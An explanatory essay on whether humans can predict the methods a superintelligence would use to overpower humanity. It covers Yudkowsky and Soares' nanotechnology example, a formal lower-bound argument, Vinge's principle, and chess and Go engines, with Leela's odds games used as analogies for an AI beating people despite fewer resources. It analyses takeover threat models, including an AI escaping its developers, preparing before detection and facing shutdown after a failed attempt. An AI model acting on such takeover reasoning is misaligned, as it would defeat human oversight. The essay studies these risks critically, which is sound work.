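# Predicting the technologies a superintelligence would use: what can be known and what cannot

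## The claim, its premises and its terms

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that is better than every human, and than humanity collectively, at almost every mental task. Some researchers argue that such a system, if its goals conflicted with human ones, could take control of the world and that people couldn't stop it. It is natural and fair to ask how it would do this. The question is hard to answer because it requires predicting the plan of a system that is assumed to plan better than the person answering.

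The best-known recent statement of this view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. In *Hard Calls and Easy Calls*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the book's online supplement as the place for background that its core argument does not need. The supplement's page for the sixth chapter, *We'd Lose*, lists several forms of the "how" question. Some readers ask how an AI could beat humanity in a fight, or how it could threaten anyone while stuck inside a computer. Others suspect that the idea rests on impossible science-fiction technology, or that even a superintelligence would need a long time to develop a decisive advantage. The first two concerns are about strategy, the third is about physics and the fourth is about speed, so a single example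 is unlikely to settle them all.

Yudkowsky and Soares give molecular nanotechnology as their example in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of the supplement. The term refers to proposed machines that build products by placing atoms or molecules exactly where a design requires. They describe microscopic factories that run on sunlight, take raw material from the air, double in number every hour and join together to make things as large as power plants. They think that if an AI reached this technology a few months before anyone else, it could plausibly use the lead to destroy every competitor.

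They then qualify the example heavily. Their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could work out such machines, but they see no guarantee that its first move would involve nanotechnology, since it might find something faster and more efficient. If it could build such machines and spread them across the Earth, though, "whatever it did wind up doing would be at least that decisive". They add that the book's case does not depend on this guess, because humanity would lose even if there were no technology that let a superintelligence win immediately.

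Yudkowsky and Soares name a technology, decline to predict that a superintelligence would use it, and still keep their conclusion. A sceptical reader may find this slippery. Whether they are justified depends on an argument they leave mostly implicit.

### The argument in steps

Call the example technology T. The argument then has four premises.

1. T is physically possible: the laws of nature permit it, whether or not anyone could build it now.
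2. The agent could build T in time, which means from its starting resources and within the period that matters.
3. The agent picks whichever available option serves its goal best.
4. Its options include some that nobody has thought of.

Therefore the result is at least as good for the agent as the result of using T, although the agent may well not use T.

The conclusion depends on keeping method and outcome apart. The method is the particular means an agent uses. The outcome is the state of the world it brings about. The argument puts a floor under the outcome, as judged by the agent's own goal, and leaves the method open. (Writers on AI risk have a name for the state of mind this produces, Vingean uncertainty: being less sure of a smarter agent's actions while being more sure of their result.)

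Premise 2 implies premise 1, since nobody can build what nature forbids. Premise 1 is listed separately because much of the published evidence supports only that premise, and getting from there to premise 2 takes further evidence of a different kind. The floor does not depend on premise 4. Without premise 4, the agent still does at least as well as T would let it, but we lose the reason to doubt that T itself would be the method. A critic who complains that an appeal to unknown methods is untestable is therefore objecting to premise 4, and that objection does not affect the floor. Rejecting premise 2 does remove the floor, and premise 4 cannot restore it, because the unknown options might all be worse than T would have been.

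Premise 3 depends on the agent's estimates, which can be wrong. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website of explainers about AI alignment, states the rule precisely for a chess program, which plays a move when its own estimate of that move's expected value exceeds its estimate for every other move. A surprising choice by a strong agent is therefore usually a sign that the agent found something better than the observer's favourite candidate. But an option that looked better than T may turn out worse. Another Arbital article concedes that a superintelligence would not know everything and might be unable to count the hydrogen atoms in the Sun exactly. It claims only that no human or group of humans could say in advance which way the superintelligence's estimate would err. On that reading, the floor holds for what one should expect of the agent, and an unlucky agent could still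 end up below it.

In support of premise 4, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a scientist in 1850 would have had a very hard time guessing many of the inventions of the following century. MIRI's essay *The Problem* (2025) argues that people could anticipate a hundred novel lines of attack and still have covered only a tiny fraction of those open to a superintelligence. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* goes further and describes strategies that humans would fail to recognise in advance as successful, because the strategies rely on facts humans do not have.

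### The formula, and a worked example

Let A be the set of options that the agent could actually carry out in time, and let v(a) be how well option a serves the agent's goal. If T is in A, then

**max { v(a) : a ∈ A } ≥ v(T)**

This follows from the definition of a maximum and doesn't depend on any fact about AI. Adding an option to A can raise the left-hand side but never lower it, so the inequality holds even if we don't know what else A contains. The empirical questions are whether T is in A (premise 2) and whether the agent finds and takes the best option, or something close to it (premise 3).

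Suppose that T has 99 rivals in A that nobody has conceived of, and that the values of all 100 options are drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties. By symmetry, each option is equally likely to be the best, so a prediction that the agent will use T has a 1 in 100 chance of being right. But whichever option is best, it is at least as good as T. If the values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, T scores 0.5 on average, while the best of the 100 scores about 0.99. The rivals therefore make it unlikely that the agent will use T, but they raise the expected value of the outcome.

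The figure of 1 in 100 is an illustration rather than an estimate, since nobody knows how many rivals T has. People also tend to name the most powerful method they can think of, rather than one chosen at random. If T is the best of ten known methods and ninety others remain unknown, it is the best of all hundred with probability 1 in 10. Its chances are even better if it is already close to the limit of what physics allows. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a T that scores 0.99 beats all 99 rivals about 37 percent of the time. "It would probably use something else" is therefore a stronger claim than premise 4, because it requires many good rivals and a T well below the physical limit. Yudkowsky and Soares do have a reason to think T is below that limit. They describe the published designs for molecular nanotechnology as deliberately conservative, chosen because they were easy to analyse.

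The formula also does not by itself justify the words "at least that decisive". The function v measures how well an option serves the agent's goal, and it may count cost, delay and risk as well as power. An agent whose goal was to prove theorems might rate a quiet purchase of computing time above a seizure of the planet, if the seizure carried some danger of failure. The inequality would still hold, and nobody would lose anything. Reaching "at least that decisive" requires a further assumption, that control over the world serves the agent's goal well enough to outweigh the drawbacks of taking it, which may be true but does not follow from the mathematics.

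v(T) is called a lower bound, meaning a level of capability that someone has shown to be attainable and that the true maximum must equal or exceed. Yudkowsky and Soares use the phrase slightly differently in the supplement. They treat living cells as a lower bound on what tiny machines can do, and *Nanosystems* (1992), Eric Drexler's engineering study of machines built atom by atom, as a source of a higher one. Both are bounds on what physics permits anyone to do, given any amount of time. The argument requires a bound on what one agent can do from where it starts, perhaps within months, and deriving that from a bound on what physics permits requires premise 2.

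### Four statements that people run together

Much of the confusion in debates about T comes from treating evidence for one of the following statements as evidence for another.

| Statement | What bears on it | Its place in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| T is possible | Physics, and working examples in nature | Premise 1 |
| The agent could build T in time | Tools, materials, experiments, the pace of research | Premise 2 |
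| T would suffice | What humans and other AIs could do to resist | Not a premise, but "humanity loses" does not follow without it |
| The agent will use T | How T compares with every other option | Not needed, and the conclusion leaves it open |

The supplement gives the example of a flawless one-kilogram diamond sphere, which is easy to describe on paper but much harder to make. This illustrates the difference between the first row and the second. The third row is independent of both. An agent might easily build a technology that then failed to win it anything. The lower bound would still be valid but of no interest, because an agent can do at least as well as a failed attempt and still fail.

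A definition of superintelligence can assume the third row without argument. The definition given above, which follows the book's wording, covers only mental tasks. MIRI's *The Problem* defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military ones. Anyone who starts from that definition has gone a long way towards assuming that the AI would win. The question is then whether being better at mental tasks would produce that kind of superiority.

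Yudkowsky and Soares mostly keep the four separate. They write that showing nanotechnology to be achievable in principle does not show that early smarter-than-human AIs could build it. They guess that these AIs could, because the work seems to be mostly thinking. Near the end of the page, though, they say the most likely outcome is that a superintelligence finds some technology at least as powerful as nanotechnology "and then humanity just loses". That sentence combines the second and third rows, and a reader who accepts the physics may not notice that they have agreed to both.

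### Where the disagreements fall

Disputes about Drexler's designs, and about whether calculation can establish that a machine would work before anyone has made one, concern premise 1, while the argument over laboratory time concerns premise 2. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for the legal and security publication Lawfare, Kraus (2025) accepts that clever simulation and careful experiment could speed research up a great deal, but doubts that inventing microscopic self-replicating factories would be easy, especially for an AI that was only moderately superhuman. The AI's level of ability matters because the set A belongs to a particular agent at a particular moment. A mature superintelligence may have options that are not available to the system that first has to get past its developers.

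Premise 3 is at issue when people ask how far greater ability leads to reliable success, and whether lessons from chess apply to a world with more luck and more hidden information. The charge of untestability applies to Premise 4.

Whether T would be enough is a separate dispute. Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power. He adds that by the time a full superintelligence exists, it might face billions of highly competent AI agents as well as billions of people, many with reasons to stop any single agent from taking over. By his account, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to keep those other agents on their side, and that the agents might cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. Detailed takeover stories bear on both this question and premise 2, since they have to show the AI acquiring its means and succeeding with them.

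None of the four premises implies that the agent has a reason to act against anyone. An AI whose goal was to cure disease could satisfy all of them, and the conclusion would then be that it cures disease at least as well as T would allow. The threatening version assumes that the agent's goals conflict with ours, which needs a separate argument. MIRI argues that almost any goal unrelated to human welfare is easier to reach with more resources and control, and that humans both use up resources and could build a rival superintelligence. MIRI also concedes that predicting the specifics of what a superintelligence would do "seems impossible today", but denies that this makes good outcomes as likely as bad ones, just as a lottery ticket can only win or lose but is much more likely to lose.

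Kraus is not persuaded by the book's claims about a superintelligence's goals. The book relies on an analogy between training an AI and natural selection, which shaped humans to reproduce and left them craving ice cream. Kraus objects that evolution had no engineer who could pause the process, try out test cases and make changes. He and MIRI could agree on every line of the numbered argument and still disagree about whether a superintelligence would use its methods, whatever they were, against people.

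## Why a smarter agent's moves are hard to predict

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, ran into this difficulty when writing fiction. He thought of writing a sequel to his story "Bookworm, Run!" about the first human with amplified intelligence, but never did. When he once tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital quotes Vinge's account, which concludes that writers face this problem whenever they imagine intelligences greater than their own, and that once people create such intelligences, extrapolation will break down and the world will pass beyond our understanding.

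An author can't give a character a cleverer plan than the author can think up, though authors can cheat by spending a year on what the character works out in a second, or by arranging the plot so that a guess comes true. This limit doesn't imply the broader claim that the whole world becomes incomprehensible, and Arbital explicitly rejects the idea that we can know nothing about minds smarter than ours.

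Chess is the usual example of why a smarter agent's moves are hard to predict. IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. A spectator who could predict Deep Blue's exact move in any position could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Almost nobody can play that well, so almost nobody can make those predictions. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the general rule that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Even Deep Blue's programmers had to give up the ability to foresee its every move in order to build a program that played better than they did.

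### What the argument rules out

The contradiction in this argument arises only if the spectator predicts every move correctly, in every position. Someone who foresees only the obvious recaptures doesn't become a much stronger player by doing so. A spectator who guessed nine moves in ten correctly, with each guess independent of the others, would have only about a 1.5 percent chance of getting 40 in a row right, and a single wrong guess at a bad moment can lose a game. A spectator can therefore guess well and still be a much weaker player than the one they are watching.

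The argument also allows predictions about the kind of move Deep Blue will make. A spectator can be sure that the next move will be legal, and nearly sure that it won't give away the queen for nothing, but can't work out what to play from these predictions alone.

A reader of Arbital's article objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through all its computations with pencil and paper. This is correct in principle, though, as the reader admits, it would take infeasibly long. Arbital's wording allows for the point, since it refers to prediction "without machine aid". Vinge's principle is best read as a claim about what someone can predict with their own abilities in the time available. Anyone with a second copy of the program and enough computing power could run it to see its move.

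### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Yudkowsky devised a thought experiment to distinguish a strong chess player whose moves we can't predict from a random number generator. An early version, in his *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), used Kasparov as the strong player, and Arbital's later version uses Deep Blue.

Suppose an observer assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make in each position, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. If there are 20 legal moves and the observer has no idea which is best, the observer gives each one 5 percent. The observer then makes the same prediction about both programs' next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue, which chooses its moves blindly.

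A simplified case shows how both expectations can be reasonable. Say that one of the 20 moves wins, the other 19 lose, and Deep Blue always finds the winner. The observer knows all this but can't tell which move it is. For either program,

**P(win) = Σ P(program plays x) × P(x wins, given that the program plays x)**

where the sum runs over the 20 moves. The first factor is 0.05 for every move and for both programs. The second factor is different. RandomBlue's choice carries no information about which move is good, so the second factor stays at 0.05 and the total is 20 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 5 percent. Deep Blue plays a move only if it wins, so the second factor is 1 and the total is 20 × 0.05 × 1, or 100 percent. If a game required three such moves in a row, RandomBlue would succeed once in 8,000 games.

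So the observer believes that Deep Blue's moves are connected to what works, and the list of move probabilities leaves that belief out. Arbital attributes this gap to the observer's lack of logical omniscience. The position on the board already determines which move wins, so an observer with unlimited computing power could work out that move and assign it a probability of 100 percent. RandomBlue would then play exactly as Deep Blue does.

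One reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that there is a range of RandomBlues between these extremes. A version built from a grandmaster's probabilities would be a dangerous opponent. Another reader doubted that the random player would make dreadful moves, since a sensible forecaster would give them almost no chance. But the forecaster must first recognise that those moves are dreadful, and small chances add up. If the forecaster gives blunders a 1 percent chance on each turn, RandomBlue has about a one in three chance of blundering at least once in 40 moves.

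A third complaint concerned the word "calibrated". A forecaster is calibrated if things given a probability of 5 percent happen 5 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Someone who gives equal odds to every legal move always passes that test, but so does someone who gives even odds on a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100. Calibration shows only that forecasters have been honest about their ignorance, and they may still be very ignorant.

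The same difference explains why the observer should interpret surprising moves from the two programs in opposite ways. When all 20 moves have a 5 percent probability, none is more surprising than another, so suppose instead that the observer gives a routine recapture 60 percent and a queen sacrifice 1 percent. If RandomBlue sacrifices its queen, it has randomly picked a move that the observer had good reason to think poor, and the observer expects to win sooner. If Deep Blue sacrifices its queen, it has probably found a better move than the one the observer favoured, as strong agents usually have when they surprise us, and the observer should expect to do worse than before.

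Interpreting a surprising move this way requires prior confidence in the program. Someone who thought Deep Blue might be malfunctioning would be less alarmed by a queen sacrifice, and might be right. Surprise alone is also not evidence of superior intelligence. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a program less capable than a human overall can be unpredictable merely because it searches among options that humans handle badly, and that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things are of this kind.

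### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to prove Vinge's observation formally. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions a system will take, even if we know its ultimate goals. His proof is by contradiction, in four steps.

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
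2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The argument depends most on step 3, which measures intelligence by the decisions someone reaches, regardless of how long they took or what tools they used. This matters because the person with pencil and paper, given centuries, could reproduce a program's choices without being as smart in any ordinary sense. Step 3 also requires the predictions to cover a wide range of decisions. Anyone can predict that a superintelligence playing noughts and crosses will block a line of two, but that doesn't make them any smarter.

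The proof shows that, under those conditions, no unaided person can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. The person would get at least one wrong, but the proof doesn't establish whether that means one in a million or nearly all of them. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can still be better than random and describes his result as a limit on its accuracy, though the proof doesn't put a number on that limit.

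He does add a measure of unpredictability, Bayesian surprise, which is the difference between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing what the system does. He suggests, as a simple heuristic, that the surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the observer and the system. He doesn't derive this, and it can't hold everywhere, because in noughts and crosses a wider gap makes no difference.

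Yampolskiy's proof essentially extends the chess argument to decisions in general, but it drops a restriction it needs, Arbital's limit to domains where perfect play is out of reach. He also cites two older results from computer science. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is that some processes are so complex that the only way to learn what they do is to run them. Both apply to programs with no intelligence at all, so neither supports the claim that smarter agents are harder to predict. Rice's theorem also does not rule out proving things about a particular program. And irreducible processes can be predictable in outline. Yampolskiy reports that Israeli and Goldenfeld found simpler models that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of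 such systems without the small-scale details.

His review of earlier writing includes two replies to Vinge about the kind of thing an advanced AI might do. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that we can at least rule out anything the laws of physics forbid. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected that if several independent AIs competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. Neither reply conflicts with the proof, because neither is a prediction of a specific action.

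Yampolskiy draws a stronger conclusion about safety, that unpredictability will forever make 100 percent safe AI impossible. This assumes that nobody can make a system safe without foreseeing everything it will do. Chess gives a small reason to doubt this, because a program restricted to legal moves can't make an illegal one, however clever it is. The proof doesn't address whether anything could confine a superintelligence in the same way.

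### Games whose best play is known

Superior intelligence brings no advantage in a game that people can already play perfectly. In tic-tac-toe, even a flawless player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies. The wording of Vinge's principle excludes such games. The copying argument does not work for them because the human already plays as well as anyone can.

Even in a solved game, a perfect player's exact move can be hard to predict, because several moves may be equally good. All nine opening moves in tic-tac-toe lead to a draw if both sides then play correctly, so a perfect player might choose any of them. A human who can't guess the opening can still play to a draw, so in a solved game, being unable to predict a player doesn't imply being unable to match it.

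Even in a solved game, moves can be hard to predict for a player who doesn't know the solution. Computers have solved checkers, but a person can't memorize the solution, so someone playing without a computer will still face moves they didn't foresee.

The exception applies only if the game is closed as well as simple. Arbital jokingly describes a tic-tac-toe program that turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face. Every game takes place inside a world with many more possible moves than the board has. Someone who relies on this exception to predict a superintelligence has to show that the superintelligence can act only within the game.

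### How often strong players find the engine's move

Chess offers unusually good data on how far people fall short of predicting a stronger player's exact moves. Modern engines are so far ahead of the best humans that Regan and Haworth's *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* treats them as a "relatively omniscient" guide to the quality of human moves. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, detects cheats by looking for players whose moves match an engine's suspiciously often, so he needs to know how often honest players' moves match.

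Human chess players choose the same move as an engine quite often. *Statistics and Analytics in Chess* (Regan, 2013) gives a rate of 57.8 percent for players rated 2800 on the Elo scale (world-champion level) and 45.8 percent for players rated 2000 (strong amateurs). The rate changes by exactly 1.5 percentage points for every 100 rating points, which suggests that Regan fitted a line to the data. The players were trying to find good moves, not to guess the engine's, but someone guessing a stronger player's move can hardly do better than look for the best one. In Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), an amateur who uses this method makes identical guesses for Kasparov and for an ordinary grandmaster, but still expects Kasparov to beat the grandmaster.

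Even at 57.8 percent accuracy per move, the chance of matching 40 moves in a row would be about 3 in 10 billion if the moves were independent. They aren't, but the calculation gives a rough idea of how quickly the chance of matching every move falls as a game gets longer.

Many of the moves that differ from the engine's are only slightly worse. Regan puts the average error at 0.048 pawns per move for players rated 2800. Since a matching move has no error, that comes to about 0.11 pawns for each move that differs, and about 0.19 pawns for players rated 2000. Engines also disagree with each other. ChessBase, a chess news site, discusses a game in which five of a player's moves matched the engine Stockfish, but seven matched the first choice of at least one top engine. Regan also observes in *Chess Research and Public Interests* (2026) that a single engine often changes its choice as it searches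 deeper. He adds that the wider the gap in value between the best move and the next best, the more likely a strong human is to find the best one. People are therefore worst at predicting an engine's move when several moves are nearly as good, which is also when a wrong guess matters least.

The rate also depends on the positions. Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal shared first place at Montreal in 1979, yet Tal had the highest match rate in the tournament, at 61.6 percent, and Karpov the lowest, at 49.9 percent. An engine's moves are harder for people to predict in positions from engine games. Regan projected that a player rated 2700 would match Stockfish 4's choice less than 47 percent of the time in positions it faced in an engine tournament, compared with 56.3 percent in his general table.

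These figures complicate the remark that a superintelligence "would probably use something else". In chess, the best human's first choice matches the engine's more than half the time, so a large gap in ability doesn't by itself make our best guess a bad one. But a chess player can see every legal move, usually a few dozen, while nobody has a complete list of the technologies open to a superintelligence. We can't guess an option we haven't thought of. Chess therefore probably makes our chances look better than they are, though we can't work out from it by how much.

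### Move 37

The best-known surprise by a game-playing program came in Go, a board game with many more possible positions than chess. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. It won the second game, on 10 March, with several creative moves that surprised the expert commentators, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016). The most famous was its 37th move. A comment on Google Arts & Culture says that the move went against all conventional teaching, and that AlphaGo had calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose it.

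AlphaGo could produce such a number because its developers had trained it on a huge collection of human moves to predict what a person would play next. It had then trained by playing a vast number of games against itself, which led it to rate the move highly as a way to win, even though it calculated that a person was unlikely to play it.

The figure of one in ten thousand is a program's estimate for one move, which people remember because it was the most startling of the match. Most of AlphaGo's moves attracted no such attention, so the figure does not measure how unpredictable AlphaGo was overall.

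Lee Sedol surprised AlphaGo in the fourth game with his 78th move, to which the program had reportedly also given odds of about one in ten thousand. The move led to AlphaGo's only defeat of the match. One of its developers later said the team had fixed the weakness behind the loss. A weaker player can evidently surprise a stronger one sometimes. This is consistent with Vinge's principle, which limits only what the weaker player can predict.

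### Teaching grandmasters to see what AlphaZero sees

If people fail to predict a program because they lack its knowledge, giving them some of that knowledge should help them predict it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess entirely by playing against itself, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

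They began by looking for concepts inside AlphaZero's neural network. For a given position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it rated lower, and searched for a simple direction in the network's internal activity that told them apart. They then filtered these candidate concepts twice. The first filter kept concepts that were teachable, meaning that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero played better in new positions after training on examples of the concept. It also required that the weaker version agreed with the full one on fewer than a fifth of the best moves before this training. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. The second filter kept concepts that were new, judged by whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct them better than patterns from human games could. It removed 27.1 percent of the rest.

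Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles built from the surviving concepts. They first worked through a set unaided, next studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions but no labels or explanations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the scores directly measure how well the players could predict AlphaZero's moves.

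| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The starting score of 25 percent is far below Regan's rates because Schut and colleagues had looked for difficult positions, in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. In one of them, the grandmaster made a natural developing move, placing a bishop on e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated it to e3. A few moves later AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which would have left White losing if the pawn's advance had not weakened Black's king. To predict AlphaZero's first move, a player would have had to understand the whole sequence.

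All four players improved, but the evidence is modest. Across the 13 concepts, performance rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. By the usual formula, those counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported, though probably still real. All four players received the same kind of training, so there was no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, and describe the result as a proof of concept.

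Earlier work gives some reason to expect that such teaching can succeed. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be recovered from the network, though it was trained without human games. AlphaZero's surprising moves often combine ideas that grandmasters know, but in ways that grandmasters' training discourages.

The grandmasters could also study AlphaZero's answers before trying to predict more of them, which nobody can do with a future superintelligence. They were the best chess players in the world, and they still missed slightly more than half of its moves in the new puzzles.

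## When its success is easier to predict than its moves

The grandmasters who struggled to predict AlphaZero's moves would have had little trouble predicting who would win a match against it. This confidence in the result is the second half of Vingean uncertainty, and chess players rely on it whenever they use ratings. The Elo system forecasts a game from the two players' ratings alone:

**E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))**

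Here d is the stronger player's lead in rating points, and E is that player's expected score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as one half. A 400-point lead gives an expected score of 0.91, and an 800-point lead gives 0.99. The formula doesn't depend on which moves are played, so someone who knows nothing about chess openings can use it as well as a grandmaster can.

The forecast works in chess because past games have measured the gap in skill, the players start with equal forces, luck has little influence, and everyone knows that both players want to win. A conflict between an AI and humanity would only partly share these features.

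### What the forecast depends on

Anyone who supposes a conflict with a future AI has already supposed that it has a goal humans would prevent it from reaching. That is enough to expect the AI to try to win, even though its ultimate goal may be unknown, but it isn't always enough to predict how hard the AI will try. Leela Chess Zero, a free engine in the style of AlphaZero, has versions that play humans without some of their own pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event at which Leela often allowed an early draw by repetition, because it treats its opponents as strong enough to score 50 percent. Weaker players took the draws, while stronger ones played on. A spectator who expected Leela to play for a win in every game would have overestimated how hard it would try against the weaker players.

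Measuring the gap in skill is harder. Leela's superiority in ordinary chess is beyond doubt, but its play deteriorated quickly when its developers first took several pieces away. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the network seemed to play as if missing bishops were still on the board, and it neglected the weaknesses that their absence caused. The developers had to train a new network for handicap play, because skill at one game had not fully carried over to a slightly different one. Nobody has measured any AI's skill at fighting humanity, and the definition of superintelligence covers only mental tasks.

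Unlike chess, war involves chance and hidden information, but skill still counts. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), by the AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala, cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who give poker and warfare as examples of activities where the best moves reliably improve the chance of success but don't guarantee it.

How much luck matters depends on how the contest is structured. Someone with a 55 percent chance of winning each round has about an 84 percent chance of winning most of 101 independent rounds. Someone who must complete ten steps in a row, with a 90 percent chance at each, succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. An AI that could recover from failures and try again would be like the player with 101 rounds, while one that people would shut down after a single visible mistake would be like the person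 with ten steps, and could fail despite being very good at each.

The assumption of equal forces is the furthest from reality. An AI at odds with humanity might begin with no territory, army or body, and run on computers that people own and can switch off. The forecast holds only if skill can make up for missing resources. Chess players have long tested this by "giving odds", where the stronger player starts the game without some pieces.

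### Winning from a lost position

The handicap versions of Leela have played more than a million games on Lichess, a free chess website. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs them on his home computers, describes their training in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. For each new network, the developers generate roughly 100,000 to 500,000 games in which a version of Leela starts with less material against programs that imitate human players. Leela then searches for moves that a person is likely to answer wrongly. A commenter in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, a forum thread about its match with the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, says it plays the trickiest move rather than the strongest and exchanges pieces only when it has no choice.

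The results below come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), *Fine-tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), and the project's Jerusalem report. A time control of 3+2 gives each player three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds per move.

| Leela starts without | Time control | Opponents | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen, while the opponent lacks a knight | 3+0 or similar | International masters and a grandmaster | Over 86% after 300 games |
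| Queen, while the opponent lacks a knight | 3+1 | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | Lost 14–20 |
| Rook | Mostly 3+2 | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses (75%) |
| Rook | 90+30 | 17 players rated from 1900 to 2463 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses (71%) |
| Knight | 15+10 | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses (83%) |

Between equal players, a player down a queen for a knight could reasonably resign before the first move. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player with a Lichess blitz rating above 2500 who could finish ahead of Leela over 30 consecutive games from that position. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at 3+1, and only Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, came out ahead, after a losing record on his first day. Players who beat Leela took more than 70 moves on average.

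*The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* estimates that each point of missing material lowers Leela's effective rating by about 70 Elo points. A queen counts for nine points, so playing without one would lower it by about 630. By the Elo formula, Leela would then lose 97 to 3 against an opponent it would otherwise match evenly. Leela can still win if it is normally more than 630 Elo points stronger than its opponent.

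This exchange rate applies only to opponents who make human mistakes, because the value of an advantage in resources depends on how well its owner can use it. A perfect player with an extra rook should win every time. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela at rook odds with less than 97 percent accuracy, as Lichess calculates it, and some players lost with 90 to 92 percent.

Time to think helps the human a great deal. At rook odds, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz against top grandmasters, but like one rated 2321 in Jerusalem, where each human had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. The opponents were different, and many in Jerusalem were young players whose ratings had probably not caught up with their strength, so time doesn't explain all of the nearly 600-point difference. The difference still suggests that humanity would do much better in a slow conflict than in a fast one.

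Moving first also matters. In spring 2025, humans playing Leela without its queen at a time control of 3+2 broke even at a Lichess rating of 2767 when Leela had White and 2607 when it had Black, according to Kaufman's *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. One extra move at the start was therefore worth 160 rating points, about a quarter of a queen at the exchange rate above. An AI that began preparing before anyone knew of a conflict could have many extra moves.

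Leela's results in casual games probably overstate its strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that people who start winning consistently stop or choose a harder setting, while people who keep losing find it interesting and continue. Opponents may also copy Leela's quick pace and play worse than usual. The prize money in Jerusalem gave players a reason to take more care, but they played only 31 games at rook odds there.

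The results refute the general claim that a large material advantage always beats a large advantage in skill, but they don't show how much skill is needed to overcome a given material disadvantage outside chess. No amount of skill lets a lone king give checkmate, and it isn't obvious whether an AI confined to a company's servers is more like a player without a rook or a player with only a king. Chess players also can't buy new pieces halfway through or end the game by switching off their opponent, whereas an AI might earn money and rent computers, and humans might build new defences or shut the AI down.

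In a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a reader who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in his life describes beating a version of Leela that started without its bishops and knights. He lost repeatedly, then won by exchanging pieces until Leela had so few possible moves that he could check each one for danger. Limiting a stronger opponent's options may therefore help even someone who can't predict which one it will choose. It makes sense to start exchanging early, because Leela avoids exchanges and becomes more dangerous as a complicated position gives people more chances to make mistakes.

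The comparison is also imperfect because Leela learned from hundreds of thousands of games against imitation humans, while an AI would have no comparable record of takeovers to learn from. The same LessWrong post quotes an essay on AI control, which points out that an AI caught in a failed attempt would probably be in a much worse position afterwards. Humans might not get another attempt either if they lost control of the world, whereas Xiong could lose to Leela and play again with a better idea of how it played.

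### The case for expecting humanity to lose

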